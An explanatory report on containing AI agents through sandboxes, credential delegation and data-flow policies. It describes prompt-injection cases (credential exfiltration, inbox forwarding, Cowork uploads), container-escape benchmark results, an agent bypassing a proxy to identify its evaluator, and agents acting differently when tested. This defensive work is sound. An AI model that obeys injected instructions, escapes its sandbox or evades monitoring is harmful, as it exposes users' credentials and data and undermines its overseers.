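When a user approves network access to a host, a plain "yes" lasts for the session, and "don't ask again" carries over to later sessions. In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts that each command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the proxy allows access to them for that command only. This is much closer to least privilege, because the package registry is reachable during the installation but not while the tests run.

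Some tools don't work with a proxy. Most database software opens its own connections, which fail inside the sandbox even if the host is on the allowlist. If the tests in the bug-fix task need the team's shared database, the developer may have to exempt the test script from the sandbox. The exemption removes the file limits as well as the network limits, so the script runs with her full access, and the agent can edit that script.

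### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose a package the agent installs contains a hidden script that looks for the developer's private keys. File limits can keep the script from reading a key, and network limits can keep it from sending the key anywhere. The table shows what the script can do under each combination of limits.

| | Any address is reachable | Only allowlisted hosts are reachable |
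|---|---|---|
| Keys are readable | Read the keys and send them anywhere | Read the keys, and send them only through an allowed host |
| Keys are hidden | Send the project's own files anywhere | Send the project's own files, and only through an allowed host |

Claude Code's defaults put the developer in the top right cell. A stranger's program could send her keys to any allowed host that accepts them, and a code-hosting service probably would, since it exists to receive uploads. She can prevent this by hiding the keys. But the agent has to read the project's own files to fix the bug, so only the network limit protects those.

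Limits on writing files help keep the script from getting around the sandbox. If the script can change the file that her shell reads at startup, it can add a command that runs outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time she opens a terminal. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the sandbox, therefore states that both file and network isolation are necessary.

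Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Defences based on the user's intentions had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment could have stopped the attack, either by putting a file boundary around the credentials or by blocking the upload at the network level.

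A third option is to let a command use a credential without holding it. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder, which the proxy swaps for the real value only in requests to hosts the user has named. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the swap, and the feature is off unless the user sets it up.

### The effect on permission prompts

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its "internal usage". Its later article on containment repeats the figure without mentioning that it came from internal usage. Neither source gives the number of sessions or people measured, or explains how Anthropic made the comparison. Anthropic's developers may also have projects and settings that suit the sandbox unusually well, so other users might see a smaller reduction.

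A reduction of roughly that size is still believable, given that about 93% of the Codex actions in OpenAI's sample stayed inside the sandbox. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also reports a reduction for YoloFS, a research system that controls agents' access to files. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interactions with the user than the baseline and matched its success rate.

Anthropic's 84% figure measures the reduction in permission prompts, not the harm prevented. Whether fewer prompts make people safer depends on what replaced them. Removing a prompt is a real gain when the action can't leave the project folder. Developers may also read the remaining prompts more carefully because there are fewer of them, but the figure doesn't establish that they do.

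### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Sandboxing individual commands is the lightest form of isolation. Heavier forms differ mainly in how much they share with the host machine.

A *container* packages a program with its own file tree and uses namespaces to separate it from the rest of the system, but it runs on the host's kernel. A *user-space kernel* such as gVisor runs between the contained program and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself, so the contained program has little direct contact with the host's kernel. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware among virtual machines. Small virtual machines called microVMs, such as those run by Amazon's Firecracker, leave out most of the simulated hardware to start faster.

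| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What it costs | What a fault in it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands | The kernel, and every file the rules don't hide | Almost no delay, little setup | The user's account, or the whole host if the fault is in the kernel |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders the user connects | A short start-up and moderate setup | The host and its other containers |
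| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, for a small set of requests | Slower system calls, and some programs don't run | At first only the intermediate program, which still has limits of its own |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, through the hypervisor, and any connected folders | Starting a full system, more memory and the most setup | The host, if the fault is in the hypervisor; a fault in the machine's own kernel stays inside |

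Users can undo much of a sandbox's protection by giving it access to too many folders. If a developer attaches her home folder to a virtual machine, the machine still protects her kernel well but barely protects the files in that folder.

Anthropic uses three of these designs and chose among them partly based on whether the user could judge a command. Code that Claude runs for the claude.ai chat service goes into a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container has no access to the user's files, which protects them but limits the work Claude can do on them. Claude Code puts a sandbox around commands because most of its users are developers who can read a command and decide on exceptions. Cowork, a product for office work, uses a virtual machine because Anthropic doesn't expect an office worker to assess a shell command.

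In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. Nothing outside could grant it an exception, so neither a persuasive prompt nor a tired user could let a command run outside the machine. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable and the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside, which it says changed security very little. It also moved local external tools onto the host, partly because some of them need to work with programs there.

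Isolation also makes agents harder for security teams to monitor. The monitoring software that companies install on their laptops can't observe activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as watching live.

### Can an agent break out?

A container's security depends on its configuration and the kernel beneath it. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested whether models could break out of containers using SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios built by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They told each model to escape from a container with a known weakness, which ran inside a virtual machine so that any escape would be harmless. In the first round, published in March 2026, leading models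 reliably exploited common configuration mistakes, and the two best succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium-difficulty scenarios, but none solved the hardest ones. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced security professional one to two hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, soon overturned that last result by solving every scenario at least once in five attempts. Marchand and colleagues let the newer models use up to 40 times as much text per attempt, which may explain some of the gain. In all 14 runs where Mythos failed, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model's own attempt had crashed it. A crash like that would probably draw attention in a real deployment.

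The benchmark doesn't measure how likely an escape from a well-maintained system is, because the researchers planted a weakness in every scenario, nobody was monitoring, and breaking out of a virtual machine was outside the test. It also doesn't test whether a model would try to escape without being told to, though other tests do. But the weaknesses occur in practice, and a developer who sets up a container in a hurry can easily introduce the simplest of them.

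Marchand and colleagues therefore advise against relying on an ordinary Docker container alone. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which regards a hypervisor as the minimum for a strong boundary and recommends running a tightly restricted container inside it. That may be more than the developer with a bug to fix needs, but the advice seems sound for an organisation that runs capable agents unattended or hosts agents for several customers on one machine.

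### What an agent can learn from inside

An agent can learn a good deal about its surroundings from inside a sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into one of the Institute's own sandboxes and told it to find out where it was and why. They had blocked outside network access except for the route to the language models.

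The agent identified the Institute by name, worked out an employee's full name, recognised the cloud provider and reconstructed part of the internal architecture. It also pieced together an accurate history of the Institute's research themes from a list of more than a thousand model names. The researchers hid more clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information from other clues.

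The agent found some of these clues in its network settings and its own configuration files. The researchers also added a proxy to hide the Institute's addresses, but the agent bypassed it and identified the Institute again. If an agent can also reach outside services, it could include what it has learned in a request, either on its own initiative or because it followed injected instructions. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI adds that removing every clue may not help, because an empty environment is also a sign of a test.

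Hiding a few password files doesn't hide everything sensitive about the developer's work, because the project's ordinary files contain the names of servers, colleagues and unreleased products. She should assume that anything in the sandbox could reach any host on the allowlist.

### Files that other programs run later

An agent can also affect what runs outside the sandbox, because the files it writes remain after its command ends. The developer's editor, version-control software and terminal all read files in the project folder, and some of those files contain instructions to run a program. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that the security company Pillar Security found this weakness in Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, where a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran what the agent had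 written inside it.

A settings file can cause a similar fault even if an agent didn't write it. Through its disclosure programme, Anthropic learned of three cases in which Claude Code acted on a newly downloaded project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

Claude Code also refuses sandboxed writes to its own settings, to shell startup files in the project folder, and to the parts of a repository that can run programs automatically. No allow rule lifts this protection. But the list can only cover files that somebody thought of, and a new editor extension may introduce another that needs protection. A more thorough design puts the editor and version-control tools inside the same boundary as the agent, so that fewer programs with full authority open the agent's files. A development container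 does this for much of the work.

Even then, the source code has to stay writable, because the agent's task is to change it. If the developer runs the repaired program outside the sandbox, it has all her permissions, whatever limits applied to the agent that wrote it. The sandbox gives her a chance to inspect the changes first, but she has to do the inspection herself.

### Allowed services and valid credentials

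An allowlist entry gives the agent access to everything that the service at that address will do for whoever asks. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork. Hidden instructions in one of the user's files could lead the agent to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly". The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork has to contact in order to work.

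The fix was to check the session token as well as the address. A proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts a request to Anthropic only if it carries the token issued for that session, so the agent can't use somebody else's account. Anthropic also observes that the hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filters had held up across its products, while the proxy it wrote itself had failed. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that a team with limited time for review should spend it on the components it wrote itself. The benchmark results suggest that standard components also need to be updated promptly and configured carefully.

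Services on the user's own machine can give a sandboxed command even more access. The program that manages Docker containers, for example, normally has full control of the host. A developer who lets a sandboxed command contact it, so that the tests can start a container, has in effect let the command out of the sandbox. The sandbox should treat such a service as part of the host. If the tests need containers, a virtual machine with its own copy of Docker is safer.

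The last and most ordinary gap is that the sandbox has no control over what happens on the remote hosts an agent is allowed to reach. When the agent pushes its branch, the kernel handles an encrypted connection to an approved host, and the repository changes on that host. The agent could use the same kind of connection to push to the main branch or delete a colleague's branch. The host carries out the action if the token is valid and covers it.

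A proxy designed for a specific service can narrow this gap. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the real repository token stays outside the sandbox, and the agent has only a substitute that works with Anthropic's proxy. Anthropic says the proxy checks the contents of the request before attaching the real token, including whether the push goes to the branch set for the session. This enforces the developer's condition about the main branch, which neither the kernel nor a list of hosts could do. But each service needs its own check, and for most services nobody has written one, so the agent can do whatever its credential allows.

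## Credentials and delegated rights in shared services

The developer can give the agent rights on the repository host by letting it use her login, creating an account for it, or giving it a token that covers only some operations for a limited time. Her choice determines what the agent can do on the host and whose name appears in the host's log.

### Whose name appears in the log

| How the agent gets its rights | What it can do | What the service's log shows | How to withdraw the rights |
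|---|---|---|---|
| It borrows the user's login | Everything the user can do | The user, whether she or the agent acted | End the session or change the password, which also affects the user |
| It has its own account | Whatever an administrator allowed the account | The agent's account, but not who set the task | Disable the account, which stops every task that uses it |
| It carries a limited token from the user | The part of the user's rights that the token covers | The user and, if the service records it, the software that holds the token | Cancel the token; the user's own login keeps working |

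An agent that borrows the user's login needs almost no setup, because the credential is already on the laptop. Some coding agents add their own name to the commit message, but the host treats the name as ordinary text and doesn't verify it.

If the agent has its own account, its actions can be told apart from the developer's. But if a team shares that account, the account needs every right that any of the team's tasks requires. A colleague with no access to the payroll folder might then get its contents by asking the agent, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

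With a token, the service's log can connect the user to the software. The log normally identifies the product rather than the session, so two agents that the developer runs at the same time look alike unless each has its own token. Zhou and Zhang describe proposals that use identity protocols to link the user, the agent and its permissions. Even a log with those links wouldn't show whether the developer asked for the push or the agent followed an injected instruction. Finding that out requires comparing the log with the harness's record of the conversation.

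### An OAuth delegation, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give a program limited access to their account on a service without sharing their password. The Model Context Protocol uses it for tool servers that agents contact over the web. Suppose the agent in the bug-fix task needs the team's issue tracker, which has such a server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the following sequence.

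1. The agent's software, which OAuth calls the client, sends a request without a token. The tracker's server refuses it and tells the client where to find the server's authorization details. It should also list the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named set of rights, such as "files:read".
2. From those details, the client finds the authorization server, which issues tokens for the tracker. The client identifies itself, preferably with a web address where its maker publishes a description of it.
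3. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the authorization server's page in the developer's browser. The request includes the scopes, the address of the tracker's server and a value derived from the secret.
4. The developer logs in on that page and approves the request.
5. The authorization server sends a temporary code back to the client through the browser, normally with the server's own identifier. The client compares the identifier with the one it recorded earlier.
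6. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Somebody who had copied only the code couldn't do this.
7. The client attaches the token to every request. The tracker's server checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server and that it covers the operation.

Each token works with one server, and a server must not accept tokens meant for others or pass on the ones it receives. Otherwise, the tracker's server could forward the developer's token to the repository host and act there under her name. In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to specify the target server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces the current rules to failures in which servers accepted tokens meant for others or became confused deputies.

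The July 2026 release made the comparison in step 5 mandatory. According to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), this prevents a client from sending one authorization server's code to another. The release also puts the requested tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can allow "search" and refuse "delete" without reading the rest of the message. But the header doesn't contain the tool's arguments, so a gateway that reads only headers can't distinguish an email to a colleague from one to a stranger.

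These protections don't cover every tool. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and a tool server that runs on the developer's laptop and communicates directly with the client doesn't follow the sequence. It should instead take its credentials from the environment, the settings that programs inherit when they start. If the developer has stored a permanent key with full access there, the tool gets permanent full access.

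An agent's rights can also grow during a task. When a token doesn't cover an operation, the server returns the missing scopes, and the client should request a new token that covers those and all the scopes it requested before. The protocol's term for this is step-up authorization. Combining the scopes lets the client keep rights it still needs, but also rights it needed only once. An agent that began by reading issues could finish with permission to edit and delete them. If the server lists no scopes in step 1, the client requests all those the server advertises. Under the protocol, that list is meant to be minimal, so least privilege depends on the server's developers keeping it short.

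The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, considers refresh tokens and step-up authorization particularly important for agents, because an agent may keep working long after the user's last message. Refresh tokens can also extend the agent's rights long after the user has stopped paying attention to the task.

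### Agent identity at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how existing identity standards should apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate this. NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify, authorize and audit agents. It also asked about non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence strong enough that whoever took an action can't plausibly deny it later, and a shared login provides almost no such evidence.

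The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk scheduled for November. The institute's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback without a deadline. Its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as a potential one and leaves open whether a demonstration is the best way to proceed.

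Companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security had firmer views. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others as calling for agents to have their own verifiable credentials, limited authorization and revocation at machine speed. The filings describe NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as a foundation that doesn't yet fully cover agents. Some of these companies would profit from the change. Okta sells identity management, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming system based on domains.

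A NIST post about the comments presents agents as less of a new problem, describing many of the difficulties as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". That seems right for borrowed logins and shared accounts, which were poor practice before agents existed. But even a perfect identity system would only establish which agent is making a request. The service still has to decide what that agent may do, and the scopes it offers are often too broad for the task.

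### Permissions for one month or one flight

A calendar service may offer a scope for reading the whole calendar but none for reading only June. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system that can express the narrower permission. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026, and permission for a year covers everything in it.

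When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs from its arguments. AC4A starts with that set, N, and subtracts what each granted permission H₁, H₂, … covers:

R₀ = N, and Rᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁ − Hᵢ.

It does this separately for each action, so permission to read can't satisfy a need to write. The call runs only if nothing remains. Otherwise, the user sees what is missing and can decide whether to grant it.

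Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a flight booking. The user let the agent read the calendar for June 2026. AC4A then blocked a request to read July and an attempt to add an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights, but it could book a Delta flight only after the user gave permission for that specific flight. When the agent then tried to read the user's credit card details, AC4A blocked that too. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the demonstration shows that the checks work in these cases but doesn't measure how often users would choose suitable permissions.

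The same permissions apply when the agent uses a web browser. AC4A hides the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it, using a file that maps parts of the page to resources. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. This keeps ordinary pages usable, but a redesign could expose private information until somebody updates the file. Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining these mappings the system's biggest practical limitation. AC4A also relies on the applications' functions to report correctly what each call accesses. If a function reports that a call reads January when it reads up to mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit.

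AC4A permissions stay in force until the user removes them. If she gives the agent write access to a day so it can change one appointment, it can later delete another appointment on that day. AC4A also can't easily express a price limit such as "checkout under $200".

MiniScope, a system that Zhou and Zhang survey, tries to find the smallest set of permissions that covers every step of a plan the agent has already proposed. For example, if the plan is to read one message and reply to it, and the mail service offers "read mail", "send mail" and "full access", the agent needs only the first two. How much this restricts the agent depends on how finely the service divides its permissions. Here, even the smallest suitable set lets the agent read every message. MiniScope also doesn't check whether a different plan would need less access.

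### Narrower tokens and credential brokers

An agent that gives part of its task to a subagent should also pass on fewer rights. Some systems use *macaroons*, tokens to which any holder can add conditions but from which no holder can remove them. The service creates a token with a secret key K and an identifier, and computes a checksum s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can feasibly compute without the key. To add a condition cᵢ, the holder computes

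sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

and passes on the list of conditions with only the latest checksum. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that every condition holds. If the agent receives a token that expires at five o'clock, it can add "this repository only" before giving it to a subagent. The subagent can't remove either condition, because it would need an earlier checksum that it never received.

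The mathematics guarantees that the rights never grow as the token moves from one agent to another, but not that the initial rights were correct. Zhou and Zhang note that in some systems a model may choose the initial scopes, and if it chooses badly, every later token can inherit the mistake.

A *credential broker* holds a credential that the agent never sees. The agent asks the broker to carry out an operation, and the broker uses the credential to contact the service. The proxy that holds the real repository token in the cloud version of Claude Code works this way. MiniScope also acts as a broker, and gives the agent access that lasts only for the session. In another system, SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it.

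A broker prevents an agent from leaking a key or using it after the task ends. It gives much less protection against an agent that follows injected instructions, because the agent can still ask for any operation the broker permits. SUDP reduces this risk by tying each approval to one operation, but it has to ask the user more often. If the service records only the broker's name, the broker has to keep its own log of which agent made each request.

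### One summary for Alice

Zhou and Zhang state two conditions for keeping an agent within its grant. The first is that the agent chooses an adequate plan π whose required permissions lie within the grant G, or A(π) ⊆ G, as in the bug-fix task. If several plans qualify, the best may not be obvious, since one may need sensitive local files while another sends less sensitive data outside. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans with their trade-offs rather than ranking them on a single scale.

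The second condition concerns the credentials used to carry out the grant. Suppose the user lets the agent send one approved summary to Alice. The system correctly records the recipient and the document in its policy, but the mail service's only suitable token allows the agent to send any mail. The service therefore accepts a message to Bob, because the token is genuine and covers sending. Each component applied its own rules correctly, but the restriction was lost when the system turned the policy into a token.

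The survey's condition on credentials rules this out. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the tokens and checks that put it into practice. Let 𝓔(M(P)) be every effect those tokens and checks allow, α a translation of those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ the effects the policy permits. Then

α(𝓔(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

The credentials must allow only what the policy allows. If they let the agent message Bob when the policy forbids it, they break this condition even if the agent never sends a message, because the condition applies to what the agent could do. The system can block some messages that the policy permits. The user then loses some useful work, but the restriction still holds.

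The system could meet the condition with a broker that checks the recipient and the document before using the general token. For software to check the condition automatically, somebody has to describe every tool's effects in a form the software can compare with the policy. Zhou and Zhang call these descriptions *effect contracts*. AC4A's application functions provide part of this information by translating each call into the resources it touches. The descriptions need updating whenever a tool changes. A tool that starts forwarding documents to an outside service may keep the same name and arguments, so a check based on the old description would miss the disclosure. The condition also assumes that the agent has no unchecked way to reach the service, which a sandbox can help ensure.

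### Two purchases where the user wanted one

Some limits apply to a whole task, but each credential covers only one agent. Suppose a user wants to buy one item, and the agent gives the job to two subagents, each with permission to buy one. Both can stay within their own limits and still buy two items between them. Narrowing the credentials doesn't help, because each already permits only the smallest possible purchase.

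The subagents need a shared record. Before buying, a subagent has to reserve the item, and the system has to check the remaining quantity and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both subagents could check at the same moment and each find that one purchase is still available.

Retries cause the same problem with only one agent. If the shop doesn't answer in time, the agent may order again although the first order went through. Shops can prevent this by attaching an identifier to each order and ignoring repeats. Ordinary software reuses the identifier when it retries, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may make a new plan after a timeout. It might change the quantity, split the order or use another tool, so the shop would treat the second attempt as a new order.

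If the user withdraws the grant while the agent is waiting, the system blocks a retry, but the shop may already have completed the first order. The system should keep the item reserved and ask the shop what happened. If it returned the item to the allowance, a later grant for the rest of the allowance could lead to a second purchase. What revocation can achieve depends on how far an operation has got.

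| State of the operation | What revocation prevents | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the data yet | The read | Nothing |
| The agent has saved a copy | Further reads from the source | The copy, which needs separate limits on its use |
| The agent has submitted an order | New orders | The original order, unless the shop cancels it |
| A recipient has received the data | Further messages | The recipient's copy, which revocation can't recall |

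Withdrawing a grant must also cancel every token that depends on it. MiniScope cancels its session tokens when the user withdraws the authorization behind them. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a cancelled token until it expires, so short lifetimes matter. If two users have authorized the same subagent and one withdraws, VERA, another system in the survey, removes that user's link to the subagent but keeps its access as long as an independent authorization remains valid. Cancelling a credential doesn't stop the agent, which may keep working with any other access it has.

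### Harmless permissions that combine

Agents can together do something that none of them has permission to do alone. Suppose one agent on the developer's team reads customers' bug reports and writes notes in an internal wiki, and another reads the wiki and publishes release notes. Neither has permission to both read customer data and publish it, but if the first copies a customer's details into the wiki, the second may publish them. Each service's log would show only permitted actions.

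Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to search for such combinations before a company gives agents their permissions. He draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and the connection is important enough to include. An agent's effective reach is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. He then looks for three dangerous patterns:

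- An agent that can approve access can influence the agent that would use it.
- An agent that would use the access can influence the agent that approves it.
- Connected agents can reach two areas that the company requires to stay separate, such as production systems and financial controls.

In his example of the second pattern, a requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue. A deciding agent reads that queue and writes its decision to a second queue, which can release a protected resource to the requesting agent. Both agents routinely read and write queues, but together their permissions let the requesting agent influence the decision about its own access.

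To decide which connections are important enough for an arrow, Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Finance and Engineering meet one level below the top of the example company, so with F = 1.75 the distance between them is 1.75/8, or 0.21875. Two resources within the same financial controls unit, three levels down, are 1.75/128 apart, or about 0.014. The graph includes a connection if the largest distance between the relevant permissions reaches a threshold that the company sets, here also 0.21875. The requesting agent meets this threshold because it can write a finance report and the deciding agent can read an engineering policy.

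Under that measure, the graph would omit the connection between the two agents if both held permissions only within the financial controls unit, even though the requesting agent could still influence the approval of its own access. Fraud inside one department can be as costly as a leak between two. The company could lower the threshold, but it would then have more harmless connections to review. The model also treats every connection as a possible route for harm, whatever the agents exchange. Parisel illustrates it with an invented company and does not test it on a real one.

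The three patterns are useful even without the formula. A company can list which agents write data that other agents read, and check whether any agent supplies the evidence for its own approvals. If one does, the company can remove that agent's access to the review queue, give the decision to a person, or restrict which data can pass between the two agents.

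## Policies on tool calls and on the flow of data

A single agent can also combine harmless permissions into a harmful action. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise her recent emails and send the summary to her manager, whose address she supplies. The agent needs permission to read and send mail. One of the emails, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the agent follows this prompt injection, the mail service accepts the request because the agent's token covers both reading and sending.

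A list of permitted tools can't block the forwarded inbox without also blocking the summary, because the agent sends both with the same tool. They differ in the recipient and in who supplied the address, which was the user for the summary and a stranger for the inbox. A classifier might miss this difference, so researchers have built systems in which ordinary program code makes the final decision. Progent checks the arguments of each call, while CaMeL and Fides also track where the data came from.

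### Progent: rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system of rules for tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum value or a list of recipients. Progent applies the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it returns an error to the agent, which can carry on with the rest of the task.

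For the mail task, one rule could allow the agent to read the 20 latest emails and another could allow it to send mail to the manager. No rule allows mail to the outside address, so Progent would block the forwarding but still let the agent send the summary.

Writing such rules for every request would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads anything from a stranger. Some tasks need more permissions later. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The agent must also read other messages and post on Slack, but it can't discover this until it opens the email. The model then proposes new rules, but it is now reading text that an attacker may have written.

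Progent compares the old and new policies before applying the change. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy P′ allows nothing that P didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, makes the comparison for all possible arguments. If the stranger's email misleads the model into adding the outside address, the solver therefore reports an expansion. In tests, only 6% of policy changes were expansions.

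The rule for the manager doesn't restrict the body of the message, so a hostile email could still make the agent include something confidential in the summary, and Progent would allow it. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as steering a shopper's agent towards one of several acceptable products.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading the mail

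CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the stranger's text away from the model that chooses the actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a Python program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables. The planning model never reads them.
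3. When the task requires somebody to read the text, the program passes it to a second model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter records which earlier values each new value depends on. Before each tool call, it can check those origins against a security policy.

In the mail task, the program fetches the emails, gets a summary from the second model and sends it to the manager. The hidden instruction can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a second recipient because the planner has already written the program. Untrusted text can still determine which branch the program takes. If the plan includes "send an alert if any email is urgent", a stranger can trigger the alert by sending an email that claims to be urgent.

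The origins matter most when the program takes an argument from the mail. If the user hadn't supplied her manager's address, the program might have looked for it in an email signature, where a stranger could have put a false one. A policy can block the program from sending private data to an address that came from untrusted text.

This protection can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if each agent follows CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The first agent got the data from the second and put the summary into its written request to the third. The request also included an instruction that somebody had hidden in the database. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the data to an outsider as well.

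The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives the receiving agent the instruction and the data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the receiving planner never reads the summary. Agents must split every message this way, which makes some tasks harder to complete.

### Fides: labels for trust and confidentiality

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a system from Microsoft that keeps the usual agent loop but attaches two labels to every piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it.

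When Fides combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the readers of a text based on both are

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Fides can check two policies before a tool call. The first allows an action with consequences only if the model chose it without reading untrusted data. The second allows the agent to send data only to people on that data's list of readers.

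Under the first policy, an ordinary agent couldn't send anything after reading the stranger's email, because its whole conversation would become untrusted. Fides avoids this by storing the emails in variables and giving the model only the variables' names. A separate model without tools writes the summary, which Fides stores in another variable. The main model then calls the mail tool with the manager's address and the name of that variable. Fides treats the call as trusted because the main model hasn't read the emails, even though the summary is untrusted. If the main model opens the emails, Fides blocks it from sending anything afterwards, including the summary.

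The second policy can also block the summary. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If the manager didn't receive one of the emails, she isn't a permitted reader of a summary based on all of them. The first policy alone would allow the summary, on the assumption that the user intended any disclosure chosen without untrusted influence. The forwarding would still fail, because the main model never reads the instruction to forward anything. If it did open the email, the first policy would block the call.

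Fides controls the data an agent passes on, but not everything others could infer from its behaviour. If the agent books a meeting only when a confidential email mentions a merger, anyone who can see the calendar may learn about the merger. Costa and colleagues did not try to prevent such indirect leaks, because doing so would rule out nearly every public action once the agent had read something secret.

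### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, with hostile instructions hidden in the tools' results. MultiAgentDojo divides the same tasks among several agents. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten other kinds of agent, and AssetOpsBench contains multi-step professional tasks. The attacks and models differ, so the rows below aren't a ranking of the systems.

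| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Shi and colleagues report no meaningful loss |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% and 3.9% | Shi and colleagues report no meaningful loss |
| CaMeL in each agent | MultiAgentDojo, average of five models | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer on AssetOpsBench |
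| Multi-CaMeL | The same | 12.9% and 0.0% | A further 3.2 points fewer on AssetOpsBench |
| Fides | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 successes and none | From about 84% to 50%, averaged over the four environments |

Shi and colleagues tested Progent as if the user were careless, approving every policy expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The first policy, written from the user's request alone, already reduced the rate of successful attacks to 2.5%. Progent also helped with models that were harder to attack, cutting the rate from 6.8% to 0.5% when Claude Sonnet 4 ran the agent. However, Sharma and colleagues found that Progent doesn't remove every unnecessary permission.

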